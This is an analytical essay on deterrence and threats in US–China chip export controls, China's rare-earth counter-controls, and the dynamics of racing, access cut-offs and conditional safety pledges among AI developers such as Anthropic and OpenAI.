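Supporters of the MATCH Act mostly talk about capability. When his committee approved the bill, House Foreign Affairs chairman Brian Mast said that "without these tools, China can't make their own chips" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). Denying China the tools is brute force in Schelling's sense. It could also deter if it persuaded China to give up on advanced chips, but China has responded by investing more in chipmaking equipment.

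Brown's account of leverage explains why denying China chips can conflict with threatening to deny them. The United States can cut off chips that Chinese firms rent abroad at any time. When it sells chips to China, it loses control of them but can still refuse to sell more. It has very little hold over chips that China makes with its own tools. Each sale therefore increases China's computing power but keeps China dependent on the United States, while each ban gives up a threat the United States could have made later. Roosevelt faced a similar choice over selling oil to Japan.

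To deter dangerous AI development, the United States would have to name a red line, such as training a very large model without inspections, and promise not to tighten controls as long as China did not cross it. The controls since 2022 contain no such condition. Chinese firms can reasonably expect tighter controls whatever China does, and they have prepared for them. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion.

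Withholding servicing would work better as a deterrent threat than withholding new machines. ASML's machines need maintenance about every six months. TrendForce cites a think-tank report that China's immersion machines would deteriorate sharply within a year without it, while IO+ estimates 12 to 18 months. A government could withhold servicing when China crossed a line and restore it when China stepped back. So far, American politicians have discussed ending servicing mainly as another restriction to impose.

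### Taiwan's chips as a deterrent

Some people believe Taiwan's chip industry, often called its "silicon shield", already deters a Chinese invasion. TSMC's plants depend on foreign parts, software and engineers, so they would probably stop working in a war even if no bomb hit them. China would lose a supplier, which raises L, the damage it would suffer. The United States would also lose its main source of AI chips, which gives it more reason to defend the island and raises p, the chance that China is punished.

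The usual objection to moving plants abroad is that an American president might be less willing to fight for Taiwan if TSMC's factories in Arizona could supply the United States. But the United States would also be harder to blackmail, and could support Taiwan without fearing for its own chip supply. Export controls affect China's incentives instead, because China has less to lose by attacking once it can no longer buy TSMC's best chips. Both effects may be small, because China's leaders want Taiwan for reasons that have little to do with chips, and they would have to consider the danger of war with the United States even if the island made no chips.

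### What the MATCH Act would do

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act in April 2026. It would restrict certain tools throughout China, except at existing foreign-owned plants. It would also bar nearly all chipmaking equipment from the facilities of the Chinese companies Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC. The restrictions would cover spare parts, software updates and repairs as well as new machines.

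Under the bill, officials would first list the tools and plants covered, then ask the allies that make such tools to adopt equivalent rules. If an ally had not done so by the deadline, the Commerce Department would apply American rules to its firms. The bill claims jurisdiction over any foreign machine that contains even a single American part.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) is stricter on timing than the House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), but gives officials more discretion.

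| | Senate bill | House committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days |
| One possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| When American rules reach allied firms | Officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that more delay would harm national security | Officials cannot certify that every ally has matched the controls |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

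A deadline also gives China time to buy machines. At 90 a year, it could import about 37 in 150 days and 74 in the 300 days the House version allows with an extension. Both versions require officials who grant an extension to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported a plan to add the bill and two bills on AI chips to the Senate's annual defence bill. Reiners (2026) explains in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* that the bill's chances looked poor until November, when a scandal over Nvidia chips smuggled through Singapore weakened the company's influence in Washington.

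In early December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last senior lawmaker to agree to include the three bills in the defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it, and the White House could still ask for changes. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. In one concession to the toolmakers, negotiators had replaced a proposed outright ban on servicing restricted machines with a requirement to get American permission.

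### The allies object

*Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 18 November that the Dutch government had called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners. A week later the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing that his government was trying to stop the bill. On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that "the Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it." His first priority was to get the bill removed from the defence package, according to *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (Xinhua, 2026).

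The dispute then spread beyond the Netherlands. On 30 November Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Two days later, at a meeting in Paris, Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, called the bill "extremely unwise" and promised to raise it at the G20 summit in Miami. At the same meeting, President Macron said that Europe must show solidarity when a member state comes under economic pressure. The French trade minister said that all the EU's instruments remained available but that France would not "react impulsively". Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense* reports these statements. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state, which has an interest in disputes between Western allies, but it took most of the quotations from Reuters and Bloomberg.

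European governments were more cautious in private. Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, which relays reporting by Politico, says Šefčovič asked EU ministers to be discreet to avoid provoking Washington. They had also started late, having hoped for months that President Trump's relaxed attitude to chip exports would stop the bill.

In June 2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips and AI. Its opposition to the MATCH Act five months later shows that membership does little to commit a government to any particular embargo. The Dutch have banned EUV sales for seven years and restricted immersion machines for three, and they want to keep deciding case by case. Reiners adds that European governments do not share Washington's interest in weakening China's AI industry.

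The United States made its request harder for allies to accept by letting Nvidia sell chips to China, and taking a share of the money, while asking ASML to give up Chinese customers. Its grain sales had similarly undercut the pipeline sanctions in 1982. One of the companion bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. If it passed too, the allies could see the United States bearing more of the cost.

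### Why an ally might refuse

The MATCH Act is simple denial towards China, since neither version includes conditions China could meet to have the controls lifted. For the allies, it is compellence, with the elements Schelling thought compellence needed: a fixed deadline, a clear account of what an ally has to do, and a way for American controls on its firms to end once it has done it.

The threat also gains credibility because Congress would make it law, and officials who have no choice are hard to bargain with. A European official told Politico that the administration had answered complaints by saying the bill was Congress's idea. The newsletter amuse on X objects to this same constraint, because it would take away concessions that Trump might want to trade with Jetten. But Reiners thinks the White House would still have discretion over how strictly to enforce the law, which would leave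 it some room to bargain.

The weakness is that obeying would cost the Netherlands nearly as much as refusing. Either way ASML loses most of its Chinese sales. Suppose matching the controls costs the Dutch 100. If they refuse and the United States enforces the law, they lose the same 100 plus 10 more in legal trouble and bad relations. If it doesn't enforce the law, they lose nothing. With q as the chance of enforcement, they should comply only if

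q × 110 > 100

so q must be above about 0.91. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the value of deciding for oneself, which might push the Dutch in either direction. They could keep formal control of licences by complying, or defend the principle by refusing.

A reward for matching U.S. controls could change the result. If the United States offered benefits worth 30, an ally would lose only 70 by complying, and the required chance of enforcement would fall to 70/110, or 0.64. The Senate text calls for "positive incentives" and describes an agreement as the best and most sustainable way to align the controls. A heavier penalty for refusing would also work, but it would damage the alliance more.

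The Netherlands would find it harder to defy American controls than France and Britain did in 1982. The Dutch government could order ASML to keep selling, but it could not supply the light sources that ASML gets from California. ASML might also face pressure from China, which adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

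### Would a ban speed up Chinese substitutes?

Brown wants the United States and its allies to stop selling immersion DUV lithography machines to China because these will probably be the last chipmaking tools that China learns to make. He doesn't expect Chinese DUV machines to be good and numerous enough to expand AI chip production much until sometime in the 2030s. A ban would give the United States several years to deal with increasingly powerful AI.

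ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would make China develop competing technology faster (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, since China accounted for 29.1 per cent of its sales in 2025 and should account for about 20 per cent in 2026. IO+ reports an ASML estimate that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, or more than €4.5 billion based on 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion. But IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives the usual figure for service revenue as only $1 billion to $1.5 billion, so the larger figure probably includes machines that ASML would no longer sell.

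Critics with less money at stake make similar points. The Hindustan Times article notes that Chinese suppliers' share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, as controls tightened. If ASML stopped servicing its machines, the Chinese company Shanghai Aishengna could hire its local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them. ASML would also have less money for research. And the ban would affect far more than AI, since China uses DUV machines to make about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics.

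However, China was trying to build its own lithography machines long before the American controls. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* traces the effort to a national science plan that named lithography as a strategic technology. More recent controls may have increased its funding. Representative John Moolenaar, a sponsor of the bill, argues that even without a ban, China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push the company out of the market.

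China's lithography machines have also advanced much more slowly than its other chipmaking tools. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* reports plans for about five domestic immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML shipped 131 in 2025. The Chinese machines are slower and less reliable, and they depend on foreign parts, mostly from Japan. Japan can therefore influence how fast China replaces Dutch machines, and the House version of the bill covers components.

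As a rough calculation, if China went on importing 90 machines a year, it would gain 360 between 2027 and the end of 2030. A ban would leave it with more machines by then only if it caused Chinese firms to build over 360 that they would not have built otherwise. That seems very unlikely, since their planned output for the first year is 20. By the end of 2035 the lost imports would come to 810, but a Chinese industry would have had nine years to grow and could keep growing after that. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* also expects China to look for a way to make advanced chips that doesn't follow the path from DUV to EUV, and China might find one.

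ASML's claim is therefore weak for the next few years and stronger for the 2030s. Rejecting the MATCH Act wouldn't remove the problem, because Chinese firms have seen Congress come close to cutting them off and will plan for another attempt. The change to the servicing rules may matter more than either side has acknowledged. If American officials license repairs one at a time, they could keep Chinese plants dependent on ASML and still be able to withhold repairs.

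## China's rare-earth controls as a counter-threat

China can also cut off supplies the United States needs. It refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in motors, weapons and chipmaking, and in 2025 it used export licences to put pressure on the United States. That October it claimed control over goods that foreign firms make abroad with Chinese materials, much as American rules reach ASML. Three weeks later each government agreed to suspend its newest rule. Some people conclude that China can now deter American export controls.

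### What the metals do

Rare earths matter most in magnets. A little dysprosium or terbium lets a strong magnet keep working when it gets hot, so it can be used in electric cars, aircraft and missiles. Chipmakers also use rare earths in sputtering targets, slabs whose atoms a machine knocks onto a wafer to form a thin layer. Gallium, germanium and antimony are not rare earths, but China dominates their supply too. They are used in semiconductors, satellites and military equipment.

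China's share of the rare-earth supply chain grows from mining to magnet production. News Ghana's *China Suspends Rare Earth Export Controls After Trump Xi Summit* puts it at nearly 70 per cent of mining and almost 90 per cent of processing. Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) gives 91 per cent of refining and 94 per cent of magnet production. The chokepoints are therefore refining and magnet production, and a country that opens a mine but sends the ore to China for refining still depends on China.

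### From licences to a worldwide rule

In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, apparently in retaliation for new American chip controls. In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Jackson (2025) reports in *US gets rare earth reprieve from China, but not rollback* that shortages forced carmakers to pause production at some plants within weeks.

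A licensing rule lets a government hurt some customers and spare others, and speed up approvals when talks go well. Chinese rare-earth exports fell sharply in April and May 2025, then recovered as the two governments reached agreements. Exports for the whole year totalled 62,585 tons, the highest since 2014 (SunSirs, 2026). That figure covers all rare earths, so exports of the seven that need licences may have fallen, but China clearly did not have to give up much trade to demonstrate the threat.

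On 29 September 2025 the United States brought in the Affiliates Rule. It extended American export restrictions to any foreign company in which blacklisted firms together hold at least half the shares. Ten days later China announced six sets of controls of its own. The widest was MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), from China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM):

- Foreign firms would need Chinese permission to export magnets, sputtering targets and parts containing them if listed Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent of the value. Five dollars' worth in a $5,000 component would be enough.
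- China would normally refuse permission for military users, and for companies in which firms on its own blacklists held at least half the shares.
- It would decide case by case on supplies for making advanced chips, and for AI research with potential military uses.

The October rule was extraterritorial and needed more foreign cooperation than the April rules, which China could enforce by holding back shipments at its own border. A manufacturer in Germany or Japan would have had to work out the rare-earth content of its products, apply to Beijing and pass a declaration on to its customers. China could have cut off firms that refused, but their governments might have ordered them not to comply, as France and Britain did over the Soviet pipeline. China suspended the part of the rule covering foreign-made goods before it was due to start on 1 December, so it is unknown whether firms would have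 complied.

Trump responded by threatening a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). On 30 October he met President Xi in Busan, South Korea, and they agreed on a truce.

### What each side gave up

The two governments published different accounts of the deal. Both say that China would suspend its October controls and that the United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year. Only the Chinese account gives a time limit for China's suspension, which is also a year. The United States also cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points, and both sides paused measures against each other's shipping.

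The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) claims that China agreed to large soybean purchases, an end to investigations of American chip companies, and general licences for rare earths and other minerals, which it says would amount to the "de facto removal" of Chinese controls imposed since 2023. MOFCOM's statement mentions farm trade but no general licences. In December 2025 the ministry said it had approved some general licences, but the April rules remained in force.

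The legal texts are narrower than the American summary. MOFCOM's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025) suspended the six October notices, and its *商务部公告2025年第72号* (2025) suspended only the part of the December 2024 order on particular minerals. Both governments have since extended their pauses.

| Measure | First suspended until | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's licences for seven rare earths | Not suspended | In force |
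| China's six notices of October 2025 | 10 November 2026 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | 27 November 2026 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China's ban on sales to American military users | Not suspended | In force |
| American Affiliates Rule | 9 November 2026 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) brings the suspended rule back automatically after a year unless officials act again. China's suspensions also expire on a fixed date. Each side can therefore let its threat return without making a new, provocative decision.

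### Did China deter further American controls?

The best evidence that China's counter-threat worked is the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), describes the suspension as an exchange for China's pause of its rare-earth controls. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff (2025), the news came from the Treasury secretary in a television interview, not from the agency that had written the rule. That suggests the administration was treating an export control as something to trade.

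But the Affiliates Rule had been in force for about six weeks when the United States suspended it. China had made the United States reverse a policy, which is compellence. It did so partly with rules that had not yet taken effect, though some exporters were already holding back shipments until they knew which licences they would need. The United States also dropped its threats of a 100 per cent tariff and a software ban. Trump had made those threats in response to the October controls and no longer needed them once China backed down, so an American official could fairly say that the United States had compelled China.

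Washington had other reasons to retreat. Trump wanted China to buy American soybeans and act against the ingredients of fentanyl. The Affiliates Rule also burdened American exporters, who had to find out who owned their customers. The administration was already inclined to allow more chip sales to China, as its later approval of Nvidia's H200 showed.

Fear of losing minerals does not seem to have held back American controls in general, since the United States added a new one during the truce. In November 2026 it began to require licences for advanced chips going to data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) calls this the administration's most significant effort so far to regulate AI exports. China warned of countermeasures on 17 November, two days before the rule took effect, but on 24 November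 it extended its suspension of the minerals ban.

China's rare-earth controls got one American rule suspended, but there is little sign that they prevented others. The threat may have delayed American action for a year, until the scandal over smuggled Nvidia chips made inaction embarrassing. But an administration that wanted to sell chips would probably have waited anyway.

### The truce in December 2026

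Both governments have published the January dates. The US Treasury secretary announced the two-month extension in September, and agencies on both sides put it into effect in November. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) confirms the later date for gallium, germanium and antimony.

The truce is much less certain to last beyond January. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November without reaching a new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology. Six days later Washington announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20 per cent on China. China has announced export controls on certain robots that take effect on 29 December.

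The two leaders plan to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump told Fox News Xi would attend and meet him there. The meeting would take place less than four weeks before the first suspensions run out.

### The Netherlands in the middle

The dispute over Nexperia shows how such a threat can affect a third country. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips that cars use in large numbers. Wingtech was on the American blacklist, so the Affiliates Rule also applied to Nexperia. On 30 September 2025, the day after the rule took effect, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself a veto over the firm's main decisions. It feared that the chief executive was moving technology and production to China. An Amsterdam court then suspended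 him.

China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70 per cent of its chips to China for packaging. Although the Dutch government could overrule the management, it couldn't make the Chinese factory ship chips. Carmakers soon ran short, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico.

The Busan deal, to which the Netherlands was not a party, provided a way out. According to the White House, China promised to take steps to let trade from Nexperia's Chinese factories resume. On 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order. This was only a partial retreat, because the court's decision against the chief executive still stood and the two halves of the company remained in dispute.

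China had hurt the Netherlands, but it settled the matter with the United States, which also suspended the rule that had covered Nexperia. An ally that goes along with American controls has to consider that Washington may later give them up in a deal. This may be one reason the Dutch are unwilling to let the United States decide for them through the MATCH Act, though they had already objected to American pressure over ASML.

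### One state against many

China's basic threat needs no allies. Suppose the United States would gain 20 from a new chip control and lose 60 if China cut off its minerals, and that China has a 0.6 chance of going through with it. The threat deters if

0.6 > 20 / (20 + L)

which holds until L falls to about 13. The embargo in the earlier example had a leader with the same resolve but also needed three suppliers, which cut its chance to 0.31, so it stops deterring when L falls below about 45. As the target finds substitutes and L shrinks, the threat made by one state outlasts the coalition's. It also can't collapse because a partner changes its mind.

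China must bear all the lost sales itself, and each time it uses the threat, its customers have more reason to look for other suppliers. A coalition can also last longer if it controls something harder to replace, such as ASML's EUV machines.

Countering China's threat requires new mines, refineries, magnet factories and stockpiles, and building these takes many countries. At the time of the Busan deal, the United States signed minerals agreements with Japan, Malaysia and Thailand. Wendy Cutler of the Asia Society Policy Institute thought such deals would work much better if the countries linked them and pooled their money. In January 2026, the G7 countries agreed to reduce their imports of Chinese rare earths faster, and Australia chose antimony, gallium and rare earths as the first minerals for its strategic reserve. The American-led group Pax Silica is part of the same effort.

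This coalition is less fragile than an embargo, because one member's refusal doesn't undo the others' work. A refinery in Australia adds to supply whatever Japan does. The coalition's weakness is that each buyer would prefer to keep buying cheaper Chinese metal while others pay for the refinery. If China lowers its prices once the refinery opens, the investors may lose their money.

China can also treat the members differently. In June 2026 it restricted ten American firms, including MP Materials, which runs the only active rare-earth mine in the United States. In November it extended relief to the United States, but according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*, it was unclear whether Japan would get the same. A country that gets relief has less reason to spend money on escaping the threat.

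### How long the leverage will last

Estimates of how long China's dominance in rare earths will last range from less than a year to more than three years. In November 2026 Trump said that the United States would "catch" China within 10 months. Freedom Bunker finds this too optimistic given China's share of refining, and reports that China is expected to remain dominant until at least 2030. According to S&P Global, the G7 has agreed to reduce its imports from any single outside country to below 60 per cent by 2030, so China could still supply more than half even if the G7 meets its target.

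If China refines 91 per cent of the world's rare earths, other countries would, by a rough calculation, have to increase their output more than fourfold to bring China's share down to 60 per cent. Their share would rise from 9 to 40 per cent, assuming total output stayed the same. If demand grows, they would have to build still more capacity.

Experience with ordinary goods suggests that replacing Chinese rare-earth suppliers will be slow. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026) cites research on the 2018–19 trade conflict, in which American firms took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier. Most of those suppliers already existed, whereas many of the refineries needed to replace China's have yet to be built. According to the same article, firms will probably keep their new suppliers even when tensions ease, so China may not regain the leverage it loses.

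China exported 41,892 tonnes of magnets in the first eight months of 2026, more than ever before, but only 9.6 per cent (about 4,000 tonnes) went to the United States, the lowest share on record, according to *US-China-Handelsfrieden* (2026). American buyers may have found other sources, or they may be importing Chinese magnets inside motors made elsewhere. The rest of the world, including the allies whose cooperation the United States needs for its chip controls, has not become less dependent on Chinese magnets.

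From 1 January 2027, American defence contractors may no longer buy magnets made in China. The rule guarantees customers to new producers outside China, which should help them raise money. But if those producers can't yet supply enough, the United States will have imposed part of the shortage China threatened on its own arms makers.

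## Threats between AI developers

AI companies can threaten one another too, though with weaker means than states have. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell access to their models to firms that may compete with them, and either can cut off that access. A developer can outbid a rival for chips and data centres, or refuse to rent out those it owns. It can also warn that it will speed up if the rival does.

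Outbidding rivals for compute is a poor threat, because every leading developer wants more compute anyway. A company that holds back has no reason to expect its competitors to leave it more chips. A developer can, however, make cutting off access or racing in return conditional on what its rival does.

### Cutting off a rival's models

Cursor is a programming tool whose customers can choose among several companies' models. In April 2026 it formed a partnership with SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February. The deal let SpaceX either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion break-up fee, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August, and two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor.

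OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives distrust of Musk's companies as the reason for cutting off Cursor's access to OpenAI's models. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the shutoff date, which gave Cursor the longest notice the contract provided, and said Cursor would get no new models before then.

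OpenAI was refusing to supply a competitor it expected to misuse its models. The notice was not a conditional threat, because it named nothing Cursor could do to keep its access. Other start-ups might take it as a warning against selling themselves to a supplier's rival, but Cursor's loss was too small to frighten many of them. Cursor's chief executive said OpenAI's models handled about 5 per cent of its traffic. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* explains that customers could also reach the models with their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, much as Komatsu took the Soviet orders that Caterpillar could not fill.

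Anthropic had cut off companies itself in 2025:

| 2025 | Who lost access to Claude | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| June | Windsurf, a programming tool (most of its direct access) | OpenAI was expected to buy it |
| August | OpenAI | Breach of Anthropic's terms of service |
| September | Companies majority-owned from China and other countries where Anthropic does not sell | National security |

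The Windsurf case was mostly about competition. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf fell through, and when another company bought Windsurf in July, Windsurf regained access to Claude. The September rule was a case of denial, and like the American Affiliates Rule, it applied to companies based on who owned them.

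The August cut-off was the closest case to a threat being carried out, because Anthropic's terms had already barred customers from using Claude to build competing services. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had done this, and OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests.

### The threat to race in return

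Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the developers' position in July 2026 as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. Neither side can punish the other for racing if they meet only once, but if they keep competing, each can threaten to respond by racing in every later period.

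Suppose that each company earns 3 per period if both hold back and 1 if both race. A company that races while the other holds back earns 5, but only once, because the other then races too. Each values a payoff in the next period at 0.8 of the same payoff now. This number is called the discount factor. Over an endless series of periods, holding back is worth

3 / (1 − 0.8) = 15

and racing first is worth

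5 + 0.8 × 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 + 4 = 9

The threat to race in return therefore deters racing. With these payoffs, it would do so at any discount factor above 0.5, so the companies do not need to be very patient.

They do need to notice when a rival starts to race. If the rival can race in secret for two periods, racing is worth 12.2. Three secret periods raise this to about 14.8, still just short of 15, and four raise it to 16.8, so the threat fails. (The sums assume that the victim goes on holding back until it finds out.)

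The threat also assumes that there will be a next period. Let q be the chance that a company that races first wins outright, and let the prize be worth 30 today. Winning replaces the 4 that the company would otherwise earn from the later contest, so racing is now worth

5 + (1 − q) × 4 + q × 30 = 9 + 26q

This exceeds 15 once q is above 6/26, or about 0.23. A company that has already won doesn't care whether the loser races. If the prize is worth 100, the threat fails once q is above about 0.06.

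These invented numbers don't include the risk of an accident, which might restrain a company even if its rivals could do nothing to it. If racing first also carried a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that reduced the racer's payoff by 60, the expected payoff would fall by 6, and q would have to exceed about 0.46.

Faster progress may make q look larger to the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that recursive self-improvement, another name for an intelligence recursion, was starting across the industry. He took this as a reason to slow down, but someone who expects the process to give the leader an unbeatable advantage could take it as a reason to race.

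### Anthropic's conditional pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The previous version committed the company to keeping the risks from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports two justifications for the change. The first was Anthropic's argument that less responsible companies might take the lead if it slowed down alone. The second was that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

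The new pledges apply to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI research done by AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, sets out when the company would delay such a model:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
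- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

In the first case, Anthropic gives up part of a lead, and a rival can end the delay by catching up. In the second, Anthropic offers to hold back if the others do, which is close to the cooperative half of the repeated game. But the pledge depends on every relevant competitor, so one careless company can release Anthropic from it. If four competitors each had an independent 0.8 chance of proving their models safe, the chance that all four did would be 0.41.

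Neither pledge requires Anthropic to delay in a close race against at least one careless rival, which is probably when the temptation to race is strongest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to its own judgement.

In June 2026 Anthropic went a little further and said that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), makes a more generous promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence first, and to help that project instead. This is nearly the opposite of a threat to race in return. If rivals believed the promise, they would have less to fear from pulling ahead, though OpenAI would decide which projects deserved its help.

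### OpenAI promises to match

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps towards slower AI development. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its competitors did.

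Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that OpenAI would do the same. Musk also endorsed the essay but doubted that research would slow down, and he suggested that companies might instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, company computers, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* adds that METR can publish its findings without prior approval, with limited redactions for information such as customer data.

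A month later OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The pilot's terms were narrower. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

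In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the pilot but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI had not mentioned the pledge and had presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September. "Employee-like access" has no agreed meaning, so OpenAI could do part of what Altman promised without clearly breaking the pledge.

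Altman made his promise without any threat from Anthropic, which had committed to keeping its evaluators whether or not OpenAI followed. The exchange shows that companies sometimes match each other's safety measures, but it gives little evidence about whether one can deter another from racing. Admitting evaluators is also a much smaller sacrifice than pausing. But evaluators could make later pledges more credible by noticing sooner when a company breaks one. In the numerical example, catching a secret race after three periods instead of four is enough to make restraint the better choice.

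### Who could punish a breach?

Anthropic could respond to OpenAI's narrower programme by restricting METR's access to Anthropic's systems. Nobody would expect it to, because the restriction would damage its reputation and undo a policy it says it wants for its own sake.

Outside evaluators can embarrass a company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work there. It is hard to measure how much embarrassment hurts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that it matters a great deal in hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. His evidence comes from his own company. Even if he is right,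 engineers who like working at the leading company might not punish it for racing.

A company can also change a pledge openly. Anthropic's board approves changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect the company's public mission. Publishing each change makes a retreat visible but doesn't prevent it. In *A Matter of Trust*, Mowshowitz treated the February rewrite as a question of trust because Anthropic had abandoned an earlier commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might revise its commitments if competitors did not adopt similar ones, so it had not promised to keep them unchanged. Even so, the rewrite is a reason to be cautious about relying on the new pledges.

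Competitors may also distrust the motives of a leader that calls for restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A slowdown that froze everyone's position would suit Anthropic better than its rivals. Amodei admits that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, but that its lead also speeds up the field.

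### What antitrust law allows

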